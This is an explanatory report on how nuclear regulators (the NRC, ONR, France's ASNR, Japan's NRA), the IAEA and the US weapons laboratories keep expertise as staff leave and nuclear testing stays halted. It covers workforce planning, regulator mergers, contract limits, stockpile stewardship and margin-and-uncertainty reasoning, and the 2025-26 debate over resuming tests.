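The inventory depends on a new workforce planning tool, which the NRC has delayed several times and now expects to finish by the end of December 2026. The tool is evidently part of an application called NEXUS. Its design is sensible. Each employee's profile lists one or more specialties, such as oversight of the nuclear fuel cycle, and managers label every project and job vacancy with the same specialties. Managers also estimate the coming work, including the number of inspections and the hours each project needs. Comparing these estimates with employees' specialties should show where the agency will run short of people.

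Crowell warned that planning has to be more than "a data collection and dissemination effort." A manager who learns from NEXUS that the agency is two geotechnical engineers short still has to decide whether to train someone, hire someone or drop the work.

In 2022, the Inspector General's auditors had found a more basic weakness and recommended that the NRC count departures other than retirement in its workforce plans. *Status of Recommendations* (Virkar, 2026), a memo from the Inspector General's office, lists this recommendation and the audit's two others as still open. One of the others is to set clear scales for ranking the risk to each post and deciding which gaps matter most. The other is to state in the agency's policies how often it reviews its staffing plan.

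The NRC Office of the Inspector General accepts what the agency proposes to do but is waiting for the agency to do it. According to the office, the NRC said in May 2024 that it would deal with the count of other departures by September 2027, and that December it moved the date up to June 2025. It missed that date, and its replies in November 2025 and April 2026 gave the same explanation and no new date.

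About a third of the 510 people who left didn't retire, so a plan based on retirements alone would have missed some 170 departures. Including ordinary resignations would have helped, though no forecast from past rates could have predicted a government-wide offer of deferred resignation. A good inventory would still have shown which specialties had no one to spare, and the NRC could then have asked to exempt those posts from the offer or the freeze.

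### Faster reviews with fewer people

The NRC has recently made licensing decisions quickly. It issued a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in less than 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. It renewed the license of the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in under a year, its fastest renewal ever. It has since approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, in 14 months. Freedom Bunker compares those 14 months with the agency's 36-month estimate, made when it had many more staff.

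Nieh and Weaver say the agency is doing different work as well as working faster. Nieh told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works about an earlier review in which staff became interested in a ventilation system that had no bearing on safety, until managers told them to move on. He wants the NRC to "do less with less." Officials told GAO that new efficiency measures could reduce the NRC's needs by about 300 full-time positions, more than half of the net loss. The White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut 196 positions.

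The NRC's history gives this argument some support. When it had about 4,000 employees, the agency still took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. But that license covered both construction and operation. A company with only a construction permit needs a second review before it can run its reactor, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

Crowell doesn't dispute that the NRC has moved quickly of late. He told senators that it could meet its ambitious deadlines because it was "pretty much in a one-at-a-time framework," and that handling several applications for different technologies together would be harder. He also doubted that the agency had the right skills for some of the advanced designs it expects. Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, warned that people make more errors when their organization pushes them to work faster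 on complex, connected tasks. Marzano had called the decline in staff "untenable" the week before.

Critics also worry about inspection. The fiscal 2027 request would cut funding for the agency's reactor safety program by more than 8 percent, according to FedScoop. Nieh said changes under the ADVANCE Act had already saved about 40 full-time positions in oversight, compared with 30 in licensing. He considers this a fair response to the industry's good safety record. It also means the NRC is reducing inspection soon after losing some of its most experienced inspectors.

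Most stakeholders and NRC officials told GAO they were not worried about safety or timely reviews. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because the officials were assessing their own agency and many of the stakeholders evidently came from an industry that wants quick approvals. GAO considered it too soon to tell whether the streamlining had made up for the lost staff. Freedom Bunker reasonably complains that GAO didn't estimate how many applications are coming, how many hours each will take or how many reviewers that requires. Without those estimates, nobody can show that 300 fewer positions would be safe either.

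### Why speed can't settle the question

A review can speed up for many reasons. The applicant may have prepared well, as Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said TerraPower had. Managers may have assigned more people to it, or staff may have used AI tools to find relevant precedents sooner. TerraPower's review also probably began before most of the departures, so people who have since left may deserve some of the credit.

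The larger difficulty is that a manager can't tell from an early finish alone whether a reviewer was skilled or ignorant. A reviewer who finishes in half the usual time by asking half the usual questions may know that the others don't affect safety, or she may not know enough to think of them. It takes experience to recognize that a ventilation system can safely be ignored, so the strategy of concentrating on what matters most depends on the kind of judgment that senior staff take with them when they leave.

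Mistakes in reviews may also take years to appear. A company that receives a construction permit in 2026 still has to build the reactor, and a fault the reviewer missed might cause trouble only under rare conditions, long after the reactor starts up. A few years without an accident would therefore be little evidence that today's reviews are sound.

The NRC could test competence more directly. It could give current reviewers old applications with known faults and count how many of the faults they find, or ask retired experts to repeat a sample of recent reviews without seeing the conclusions. It could also count the design problems that emerge during construction and judge which ones a reviewer should have caught. Such independent checks may become harder, since the same budget request would cut the Inspector General's funds by 24 percent.

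The NRC's records of staff qualifications have improved. Golder said that in 2024 the agency could not tell, across the whole organization, who had completed a given technical qualification. It has since combined the records of more than 80 qualification programs. If it published annual counts of fully qualified staff in each specialty, Congress could at least see whether the NRC was regaining the people it needs to question an applicant.

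## Regulators in other countries and the IAEA's own inspectors

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lost 6.1 percent of its staff in the year to March 2026, about half the NRC's rate in fiscal 2025. ONR employs most of its experts directly, while Japan and France kept many of theirs in separate scientific bodies until they merged those bodies with their regulators. The IAEA advises other organizations on retaining knowledge, but it limits most of its own professional staff to about seven years of service.

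### Pay and experience at the British regulator

ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) reports an average workforce of 658 full-time-equivalent staff, down from 668 a year earlier. Median pay was £87,184. ONR is a public corporation that recovers most of its costs from the nuclear industry. It offers eligible staff higher pay as they become more competent, runs retention schemes for people with rare skills, and pays about 29 percent of pensionable earnings into most employees' pensions.

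The pay probably helps ONR keep staff, but the low turnover is weak evidence of this. The NRC usually lost about 7 percent of its staff a year before its recent troubles, so ONR's rate may be normal for a nuclear regulator in a quiet year. A better test would be whether people with rare skills resigned less often after ONR introduced its retention schemes.

Half of ONR's staff are 50 or older, according to an undated ONR breakdown, and 32 percent are 55 or older. But another 32 percent are between 35 and 49, so ONR has more potential successors than a workforce with an "age bathtub." If everyone aged 55 or older retired within ten years, ONR would lose an average of about 3.2 percent of its staff a year to retirement. That is about half of its present turnover, and close to what a workforce with evenly spread ages and 30-year careers would lose.

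According to ONR, the year's departures "caused no concern from a capacity perspective." It was reducing its workforce anyway and did so sooner than forecast. But ONR lists knowledge management among its strategic risks because it has no central store of knowledge and collects and shares what staff know inconsistently. It hired consultants to help with a project on keeping knowledge when people leave. So far the project has reviewed current practice and identified improvements, which ONR is preparing to make.

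Demand for reviewers is also rising. ONR worked on three small reactor designs during the year, and its *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) describes the industry as accelerating. ONR had budgeted £8.0 million for outside technical support but spent only £3.6 million, partly because some of the work came later than expected and partly because its own staff did some of the work. Including another £2.6 million for outside research and support, the total was only about 6 percent of operating costs.

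### The case for separate scientists

A technical support organization is a body of scientists and engineers that does research and checks safety calculations for a regulator. For example, if an operator found a crack in a pipe and argued that the reactor could safely run for another year, the support organization would make its own estimate of how fast the crack might grow, perhaps using its own experiments. The regulator would then decide whether the reactor may run.

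France had a separate nuclear regulator and scientific institute until the end of 2024. The regulator, ASN, had about 500 civil servants, and the institute, IRSN, had about 1,600 employees, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu*, a parliamentary record. A law of May 2024 merged them into a new authority, ASNR, from January 2025. ASNR (2026) presents the law as a response to the revival of the French nuclear industry. ASNR took over almost all of IRSN's work, but monitoring radiation doses with passive dosimeters, such as workers' badges, went to CEA, the French atomic energy commission.

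The main argument for keeping the scientists separate is independence. A scientist who works outside the regulator can call a reactor unsafe without contradicting her own managers. If her institute publishes the opinion, the public can see when the regulator has gone against it. The trade union CGT, which has an interest in how the state employs these experts, argues in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec IRSN* that experts earn public trust partly through ongoing dialogue with civil society. A separate institute may also find it easier to protect long-term research when the regulator is short of people to review applications.

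However, a regulator that sends its hardest questions to other organizations may lose the ability to judge the answers. Staff who make decisions can learn a good deal from working beside the people who do the calculations, including things that don't get into a formal report. They can also ask follow-up questions without waiting for one organization to write to another. This should make reviews faster, which is useful if a country plans to build reactors.

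The gain in speed should be easy to see, but a loss of independence would matter mostly in the rare cases where the scientists and the decision-makers disagree. Publishing the scientists' opinions separately from the decisions would keep much of the benefit of the old arrangement, and ASNR has set out how it will publish these opinions. It would be useful to compare how often the published opinions disagree with the final decisions before and after the merger.

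### What the mergers achieved

It is too early to know whether the French merger has improved regulation. Before the merger, ASN reported that staff had concerns but that a survey had revealed "no particular negative aspects." Members of OPECST, the French parliament's science and technology office, worried about the effect of starting the merged body without a 2025 budget, according to the office's *Compte rendu*.

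In its first year, ASNR appointed a scientific director, opened a single emergency center and began to connect its two computer systems. ASNR said it had taken only first steps toward terms of employment that would attract and keep skilled people. In March 2026 it described itself as fully operational, but that description does not show whether the scientists have stayed.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan replaced a regulator that had belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear energy (World Nuclear News, *More manpower for Japanese regulator*, 2014). In March 2014 the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), whose staff inspected nuclear facilities and analyzed their designs.

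The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014) reports that 384 people transferred from JNES to the NRA. The NRA had 1,025 staff at the end of the month in which they transferred, so more than a third had just come from JNES. In France, about three-quarters of the merged staff came from the scientific institute, so the people who used to make the decisions are now a minority.

Many JNES staff had worked for reactor manufacturers and knew how plants were designed and run. The regulator would have needed years to train people with the same experience. But more than half of JNES staff were already 50 or older, according to The Japan Times' *Bill to bolster NRA moves forward* (2013). If the staff who transferred had the same mix of ages, the NRA would have to replace at least 190 of them within about fifteen years. The merger therefore mainly gave it time to train successors,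 and the NRA did set up a staff training center.

The merger also didn't immediately make the regulator fully competent. In January 2016, a team of foreign regulators organized by the IAEA found that Japanese regulation had improved since the accident but that the NRA still needed to strengthen its inspections and the competence of its staff. The NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted these findings. The NRA might well have been weaker without the JNES engineers, but the merger left Japan with roughly the same number of experts as before.

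### Seven years as an IAEA inspector

The IAEA gives a new professional employee a contract of two or three years, then extends it by a year or two at a time, usually up to a total of seven years. The seven-year limit once applied to scientific staff but not to safeguards inspectors, because inspectors were expensive to train and the agency wanted to keep their institutional memory. *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), by the Vienna disarmament think tank VCDNP, reports that the agency had extended the limit to inspectors over the previous decade.

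The seven-year limit seems to have come from legal disputes rather than a judgment about the best length for an inspector's career. VCDNP cites a 2012 account by the researcher Trevor Findlay, who traced the limit to the 1990s, when employees whose contracts the IAEA hadn't renewed appealed to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization. In several cases, the tribunal found that repeated extensions, over about seven years, had given people a reasonable expectation of staying.

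The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice, requires recruits to attend a structured training program from March to August 2026. Six months is about 7 percent of a seven-year stay, but inspectors also need years of experience on the job. An inspector who needed four years to become independent, the upper end of the IAEA's range for nuclear specialists, would work independently for only three of her seven years, or 43 percent of her time, compared with 87 percent in a 30-year career. Many inspectors bring experience from their own countries, so most probably learn faster, but some must leave at about the time colleagues start coming to them for advice.

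The limit also has advantages. It brings in people with recent technical skills and stops employees from blocking the promotion of younger colleagues by "retiring in place," as VCDNP puts it. Countries get back citizens who know how international inspections work.

But an inspector whose contract is ending may need a job with her own government, which gives her a reason not to offend it. VCDNP warns that the policy can weaken inspectors' independence from national interests. Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, thought it also made recruitment harder. Goldschmidt (2010) recommended reconsidering both the limit and the agency's pay, because private companies wanted the same specialists.

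VCDNP proposes longer contracts for staff who need specialized training and institutional memory, such as inspectors and perhaps the analysts who study environmental samples, provided they perform well. This seems better than a single limit for everyone. But managers would have to record who was performing badly, which a fixed limit lets them avoid. By most accounts, IAEA managers rarely do this. VCDNP also suggests moving people between jobs inside the agency and sending them on sabbaticals, which would refresh their skills without the agency losing them. Countries could train candidates before they joined, so that they spent more of their seven years on inspections.

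Better training could fix some problems regardless of how long inspectors' contracts last. VCDNP heard of a few inspectors who didn't know a plant's safety rules or the legal limits on what they could demand. An inspector who doesn't know the safety rules may be delayed or turned away. VCDNP therefore wants more training in safeguards law and how to deal with operators.

The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports 249 departures of regular professional staff in the two years to June 2025, or about 11 percent a year. If everyone had to leave after seven years, at least one in seven, or 14 percent, would go each year, so the IAEA evidently lets some staff stay longer.

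### Whether the retirement waves came

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) warned of a "looming human capital crisis" at the IAEA because many senior inspectors and safeguards managers would retire within five years. The agency had a mandatory retirement age, so it couldn't ask them to stay. It also declined to hire an expert with unique skills in analyzing environmental samples because he was too old, so the United States hired him as a part-time consultant to the agency.

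Figures for the whole agency in JIU (2012), a report by the United Nations' Joint Inspection Unit, show what followed. The last column is an estimate of departures, equal to the previous year's staff plus the year's recruits minus the staff who remained.

| Year | Professional staff | Recruits | Estimated departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 810 | 73 | – |
| 2007 | 816 | 54 | 48 |
| 2008 | 793 | 64 | 87 |
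| 2009 | 792 | 78 | 79 |
| 2010 | 936 | 99 | – |
| 2011 | 957 | 91 | 70 |

The estimate doesn't work for 2010, when the staff grew by more than the number of recruits, perhaps because the agency changed how it counted them. In each of the other years, about 6 to 11 percent of the staff left. Senior-grade staff rose from 228 in 2006 to 275 in 2011. The IAEA as a whole therefore replaced the people who left, although these totals could hide a wave of departures from the safeguards department. GAO had also found that the agency had no system for measuring how well it detected undeclared nuclear activities, so even a serious loss of skill might not have shown up in its results.

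Five years after GAO's warning, Goldschmidt still called the crisis "incipient." By June 2025 the IAEA expected 78 of its 1,136 regular professional staff to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, 30 of them in safeguards. It expected 277 people to retire over seven years and another 83, already on their final contracts, to leave, which averages about 51 departures a year. About 125 people a year had been leaving. The forecast leaves out resignations and people whose final contracts haven't started yet, so it is a poor guide to how many recruits the agency will need.

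A lack of money now limits the IAEA's hiring more than a lack of applicants does. In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, because it had delayed recruitment to save money. Each vacancy attracted an average of 142 applications, though few applicants may have had the skills for the most specialized posts.

In Britain, forecasters expected growth to require more recruits than retirement would. Nuclear Engineering International reported that about a fifth of the country's nuclear workers would pass 65 within ten years, and that up to 1,580 a year might want to retire. But according to the industry's 2017 workforce assessment, annual recruitment would have to rise from about 3,000 to nearly 7,000 within five or six years, so replacing retirees would take less than a quarter of the recruits. Some people also stay on, and 4 percent of ONR's staff are 65 or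 older. Only about 1 percent of the industry's recruits, or roughly 70 people a year, would need to be experts in their subject. ONR needs reviewers who can challenge a company's experts, so it has to recruit some of them from the same small group.

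## How stockpile stewardship replaced nuclear tests

A nuclear regulator that has lost experts can still watch the reactors it licenses run, but the American weapons laboratories can't watch a warhead explode, because the United States last exploded one in September 1992. They rely instead on stockpile stewardship, a program that maintains and assesses warheads without nuclear explosive tests. For fiscal 2027, NNSA asked for about $4.6 billion for the research and assessment side of its weapons work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

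### What tests did besides produce data

The United States reports conducting 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, about 22 a year. The laboratories still use the measurements from those tests, which also showed designers how good their judgment was. When a prediction was badly wrong, the designer learned which assumptions to question, and colleagues learned how much to rely on that designer's judgment.

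Tests also gave teams a reason to practice the whole job. People had to design a device, build it, surround it with instruments, fire it and interpret the results by a fixed date. The National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) praised the laboratories' systems engineers, who make the parts of a weapon work together. But it found that without full-system tests, these engineers had fewer and fewer chances to use the necessary skills, and often none.

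The closest replacement for a nuclear test is the subcritical experiment, which uses nuclear material but produces no self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducted 34 of these between the 1992 moratorium and May 2024, about one a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The comparison with the earlier rate of 22 nuclear tests a year is rough, since some of those tests had purposes other than weapons design. Still, a designer who started in 1995 has had far fewer chances to see a large experiment through than one who started in 1965.

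### How testing ended

In 1992 Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment, which temporarily halted underground tests and banned them after September 30, 1996, unless another country tested after that date. In 1993 President Clinton signed two directives, one that reportedly continued the moratorium and another that set the policy for stockpile stewardship.

In 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it has never entered into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature. The 1992 law lifts its ban if another country tests after the deadline, so the moratorium now depends mainly on the policy of successive presidents.

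### The question each substitute answers

No single substitute does everything a nuclear test did. Surveillance, the regular inspection of warheads in the stockpile, shows whether they have changed with age. Engineers take a sample of weapons apart and examine the components, destroying some components in the process. They also fly test assemblies in which instruments replace nuclear material. According to the National Research Council, the program began to rely more on examining components and less on flight tests from about 2007. Inspectors can find a crack through surveillance, but they need other evidence to judge whether it matters.

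Subcritical experiments provide some of that evidence by showing how plutonium behaves when chemical explosives drive it to high pressure. In other experiments, scientists use a substitute metal and X-ray it as it moves. Both kinds cover what happens before a nuclear explosion would begin. NNSA officials said in 2023 that they would increase subcritical experiments to three a year by the end of the decade.

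Laser fusion facilities let scientists study matter at temperatures and pressures they could once produce only in nuclear explosions. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore focuses 192 laser beams on a target containing a capsule of fuel. In December 2022 it produced more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Physicists can predict the result of each shot and check the prediction against the outcome, as designers once did with nuclear tests. However, a capsule a few millimeters across differs from a warhead, so an accurate prediction supports the physics in a code but not every use a designer might make of the code.

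Designers use computer simulations to combine these results and judge whether a complete warhead would work. They first check that a code reproduces the results of old tests. This check is limited because a code with enough adjustable settings can match a known result for the wrong reasons. A stronger check is to have a designer predict the result of an old test without knowing it. But each designer can use a given test this way only once, and the United States hasn't conducted a new nuclear test since 1992.

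The two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, assess each other's work. If a Livermore team using its own codes agrees with Los Alamos about a Los Alamos warhead, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on one laboratory's habits. But both teams learned from much the same test history, so they could make the same mistake.

### One warhead's annual assessment

Under a law passed for fiscal 2003, the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, must assess the stockpile every year. They report to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defense.

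Stewardship of a given type of warhead starts with surveillance. The Pantex plant takes sample weapons apart. The Savannah River Site examines the system that supplies gas to the weapon, while Sandia and the Kansas City plant examine other components. If inspectors find, for example, a plastic seal that has hardened more than expected, they check other seals of the same type to learn how common the problem is and how fast it is growing.

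The laboratory responsible for the part then has to decide whether the hardening matters. Its staff may test old seals, run simulations with a stiffer seal, and look for an old nuclear test in which a similar part was out of specification. They may conclude that the weapon can tolerate the change, or that NNSA should replace the seal. If the fault makes the weapon less reliable, they can recommend lowering its official reliability rating, a step the National Research Council calls "de-rating."

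Reviewers from outside the responsible team then challenge the conclusion. The law requires each director to use these "red teams" of experts, which include people from the other laboratories. The director weighs the arguments and signs an assessment, which also covers whether resolving any problem requires a nuclear test. The commander of Strategic Command gives a separate opinion, and the two secretaries send the assessments to the president.

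A laboratory certifies a new or refurbished warhead when it first declares that the weapon meets its requirements. The annual assessment, sometimes loosely called annual certification, is a review of whether that declaration still holds. If someone found an urgent fault that required a nuclear test, the secretaries, the president and Congress would hear about it without waiting for the next assessment.

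The annual assessment also helps preserve expertise, because senior people must write down their judgments every year and defend them to skeptical colleagues. But without a nuclear test to show who was right, their colleagues' agreement is usually the only feedback they get.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to judge how much a problem such as a hardened seal should worry them. The margin, M, is the distance between expected performance and the point of failure. The uncertainty, U, is how far off the estimate of that distance might be. For the laboratories to be confident, M/U must be comfortably above 1, because at exactly 1 an error as large as U would use up the whole margin.

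An invented example from outside the weapons world shows how this works. A dam has an emergency gate that its operators can't open as a test, because the water would flood a town. From tests of the motor alone, engineers expect it to pull with a force of 500 kilonewtons, give or take 30. From the gate's weight and the friction of its seals, they estimate that it needs 400 kilonewtons to move, give or take 40. If the two errors are independent, the engineers can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

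M = 500 − 400 = 100

U = √(30² + 40²) = 50

M/U = 100 / 50 = 2

This seemingly reassuring result depends on several judgments the engineers made. Each later row of the table changes one assumption from the first row and shows the resulting ratio. In the last two rows, the manufacturer has stopped making the old seals, and nobody has tested the new type under full water pressure.

| What the engineers assume | M | U | M/U |
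|---|---|---|---|
| The two errors are independent | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Both errors could be at their worst together | 100 | 70 | 1.4 |
| The motor has lost 5 kilonewtons a year for ten years | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| The new seals will add 40 kilonewtons of friction | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| The new seals could change the friction by 40 kilonewtons either way | 100 | 64 | 1.6 |

The last two rows describe the same worry, that the seals will stick. An engineer who is fairly sure they will stick subtracts 40 from the margin, while one who has no idea adds another source of uncertainty and gets a higher ratio. An engineer who never thinks about the seals stays in the first row and gets the highest ratio, 2. Experience is most valuable in deciding which problems to include, because no formula determines that.

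The margin also depends on someone's judgment of what counts as failure. If a half-open gate would release enough water, the dam may have more margin than calculated.

The ratio is hard to interpret unless the engineers also explain how they chose the "give or take" ranges. Suppose the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. If the ranges of 30 and 40 are single standard deviations, a ratio of 2 implies about a 1 in 44 chance that the gate will stick. If each range instead has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, the same ratio implies a chance of less than 1 in 20,000.

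The method is still useful because it forces experts to state what they believe in a form that others can dispute. It also shows two ways to raise a low ratio. The dam's owner can increase the margin by installing a stronger motor, or reduce the uncertainty by testing the new seals. Weapons laboratories have the same options, but changing a part to increase the margin may make a warhead less like the design that worked in a nuclear test.

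Research on plutonium shows how much can depend on an extrapolation. A 2007 study by Los Alamos and Livermore concluded that plutonium pits could last at least 85 years, based on samples up to 46 years old and others artificially aged to the equivalent of 65 years. Somebody had to judge that nothing would go badly wrong between 65 and 85 years. Later data suggested no sudden deterioration before 150 years in the alloy that Livermore examined, so the judgment seems to have been sound. But the National Research Council noted that the laboratories had dropped plans to study other alloys after the encouraging result, which left some questions unanswered.

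### Whether stewardship is good enough

The official position has long been that the United States does not need to resume nuclear testing. A 2012 National Academies study concluded that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without nuclear explosions if it committed enough resources. In August 2024 the NNSA administrator said there were "no technical reasons" to test. Her successor, Brandon Williams, said at his 2025 confirmation hearing that "we collected more data than anyone else," according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks*.

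The weapons laboratories, whose designers once argued for testing, now say they can manage without it. This counts in favor of stewardship, even though the laboratories have an interest in the conclusion because stewardship pays for much of their science. It would count for more if outsiders could check their reasoning, most of which is classified.

A more technical worry is that old test results may not apply to new parts. The National Research Council gives the example of neutron generators, which help start the chain reaction. Sandia can seldom, if ever, make new ones identical to those in the tested weapons, because some materials are no longer available, manufacturing rules have changed, and experienced workers have left. Sandia has responded by modeling every aspect of the new generators and testing them to check the models.

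This response works well for parts that engineers can test separately, but it's harder to apply to a warhead's nuclear parts, which they can't test in full. The problem also grows with each change. One altered part may be easy to assess, but several refurbishments may produce a combination of parts that nobody has ever tested.

New designs would require extrapolating further from the old test data. NNSA is working on seven warhead modernization programs at once and wants to begin work on future concepts. A Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would authorize up to two new or modified nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts fear such designs will lead to demands for tests. A laboratory could say, without contradicting itself, that it doesn't need to test the present stockpile but might need to test a quite different weapon.

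Better models do less to address the worry about people. As the designers who took part in tests retire, the judgments behind M and U increasingly come from people who have never seen a nuclear test contradict their predictions. Even the three-year testing suspension that began in 1958 left the laboratories badly wrong about how their weapons were aging, and the current gap is more than ten times as long. Today's codes and experiments are far better, though they have also gone wrong many times. For instance, simulations led scientists to expect fusion ignition at Livermore by 2012, but they did not achieve it until 2022. Physicists who worked through that decade have seen a prediction fail, but it was not a prediction about a warhead.

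People can also easily overestimate what a few new tests would show. Suppose 5 percent of the warheads of some type had a fault that would stop them from working. One test would have a 95 percent chance of missing it, and the laboratories would need 59 tests to have a 95 percent chance of testing at least one faulty warhead. Inspecting components is a much cheaper way to find such faults. A single test would be far better at revealing a mistake that affects every warhead of a type, such as a wrong belief about how a material ages.

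Stewardship also depends on doing the experiments. In 2013 the National Research Council found that tight budgets and an excessive aversion to risk were impeding experiments with plutonium. It recommended weighing the danger of those experiments against the danger of not understanding how plutonium ages. NNSA has since sought to increase funding, requesting 38 percent more for research and assessment in fiscal 2027 than Congress had provided in the regular budget the year before.

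The strongest case against new American tests may be that other countries would learn more from their own tests than the United States would from its. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that Russia and China have done fewer tests and have weaker computing, so a return to testing would help them catch up. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) cites experts who agreed that other countries would follow an American test and learn from it. This argument holds even if stewardship is imperfect, as long as the United States has more to lose than to gain from a return to testing.

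### Trump's call for tests and what followed

In late October 2025, minutes before a scheduled meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis." He didn't specify what kind of tests. NNSA runs nuclear tests, not the Department of War, which is the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department. Sources told CNN that the announcement confused NNSA officials, and one said that "nobody saw this coming."

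Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the tests would be "system tests" without nuclear explosions (Madhani, 2025). Energy officials then tried to persuade the White House not to order explosive tests, according to CNN's sources. In May 2026 Wright again said there was no need for explosive testing, although he and Williams acknowledged that the president could still choose it (Salem, 2026, in *Wright*). Williams had said in January that it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president on this.

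In 2026, the argument for resuming nuclear tests was mostly about China, not the condition of American warheads. The United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. In April testimony, Williams (2026) cited State Department reporting that China had conducted explosive tests and tried to hide them. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told a military symposium that the suspected tests justified preparing to resume American ones, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

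*The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing, calls the available seismic data on the 2020 event inconclusive. The Energy Department believes China "decoupled" the explosion, which means muffling the signals that reach monitoring stations. This makes the accusation hard to check, because a well-muffled test and an event that wasn't a test could both leave an ambiguous record.

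On September 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reports that the department linked the experiment, which was not a nuclear test, to the alleged Chinese test.

Congress hasn't settled the matter. In April, Representative Dina Titus of Nevada asked the House Armed Services Committee to prohibit explosive tests (Titus (2026), in *Member Day Testimony Before the House Armed Services Committee*). The Congressional Research Service's July list of selected provisions in the House and Senate committees' defense bills doesn't include such a ban. The Senate committee asked NNSA for a briefing on its readiness to test. NNSA's fiscal 2027 request has no line for nuclear testing, according to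 Exchange Monitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026). But NNSA hasn't funded test readiness as a separate program since fiscal 2010, so the lack of a budget line doesn't prove that it isn't preparing to test.

Diplomacy has produced little on testing so far. American and Chinese officials informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, and the United States was open to including test sites, according to CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. On November 19, 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026) doesn't mention testing in its account of the agreement. As of December 2026, no public report indicated that the United States had carried out or scheduled a nuclear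 explosion.

If the president orders a test, existing policy calls for NNSA to be ready within 36 months to explode a weapon from the stockpile with "limited diagnostics," meaning few instruments. The 2012 National Academies study found that safety and environmental rules would affect the timing more than technical work would, and the president could waive those rules in a national emergency. Such a test might send a signal to China or Russia, but with few instruments and an existing design, it would give the laboratories much less practice and information than the tests they stopped in 1992.

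## Training weapons designers who have never run a nuclear test

A physicist who was 25 at the last American nuclear test, in September 1992, is now 59. In 2005 GAO put the average retirement age across the weapons complex at 60. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that full training took perhaps ten years, so a designer who started at 27 and finished just before the last test would now be 71. A few designers of that generation still work or consult, but almost everyone who designs or assesses warheads in the 2030s will have learned the job without a test.

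### From recruit to designer

The laboratories and plants hire mostly recent graduates and start recruiting them early. When GAO examined recruiting for its 2005 report, Sandia offered more than 1,200 internships a year and sent teams of managers and alumni to 22 universities. The contractors worried that fewer American citizens were seeking advanced degrees or technical training in the fields they needed.

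A recruit then waited one to two years for a security clearance. She couldn't start training in critical skills without one, so most sites gave her unclassified research in the meantime. Once cleared, she trained on the job for two to three years. By this count a recruit needed three to five years to fill a critical post, which is close to the five years designers said it took to become useful.

Los Alamos teaches new designers in classified courses at its Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies. Sandia's Weapon Intern Program gives engineers close to a year of classes, projects and visits to other sites. Courses can teach the physics and the history of the stockpile, but newcomers learn judgment mainly by working on a warhead program. A new designer might simulate the effect of one replacement material while a senior colleague decides which results to believe. Later the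 new designer would take on her own question and defend her answer to reviewers.

A trainee can also predict the results of old nuclear tests without seeing them. The more results she predicts, the more the laboratory learns about her skill. Suppose she gives a range for each result and claims that 90 percent of her ranges will contain the true value. The laboratory passes her if at least 80 percent do. The table compares a trainee whose claim is correct with an overconfident one, whose ranges contain the true value only 60 percent of the time.

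| Old tests predicted | Correct ranges needed to pass | Chance that the accurate trainee passes | Chance that the overconfident trainee passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

With five predictions, the overconfident trainee has a one in three chance of passing. Twenty would expose her almost every time, but that's a lot of work if each prediction takes weeks of simulation. Earlier scientists also adjusted the codes to match many of the same tests, so a trainee might do well simply by trusting the codes, and the exercise wouldn't show whether she can tell when they're wrong.

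### How designers earned their standing

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began fieldwork at Livermore in the late 1980s, while the laboratory was still testing. In his account, nuclear tests worked rather like initiation rites. A young physicist helped with other people's tests and eventually led one of his own, and colleagues gave his opinions more weight as he gained experience. Physicists became designers partly by committing to a prediction and waiting for the result.

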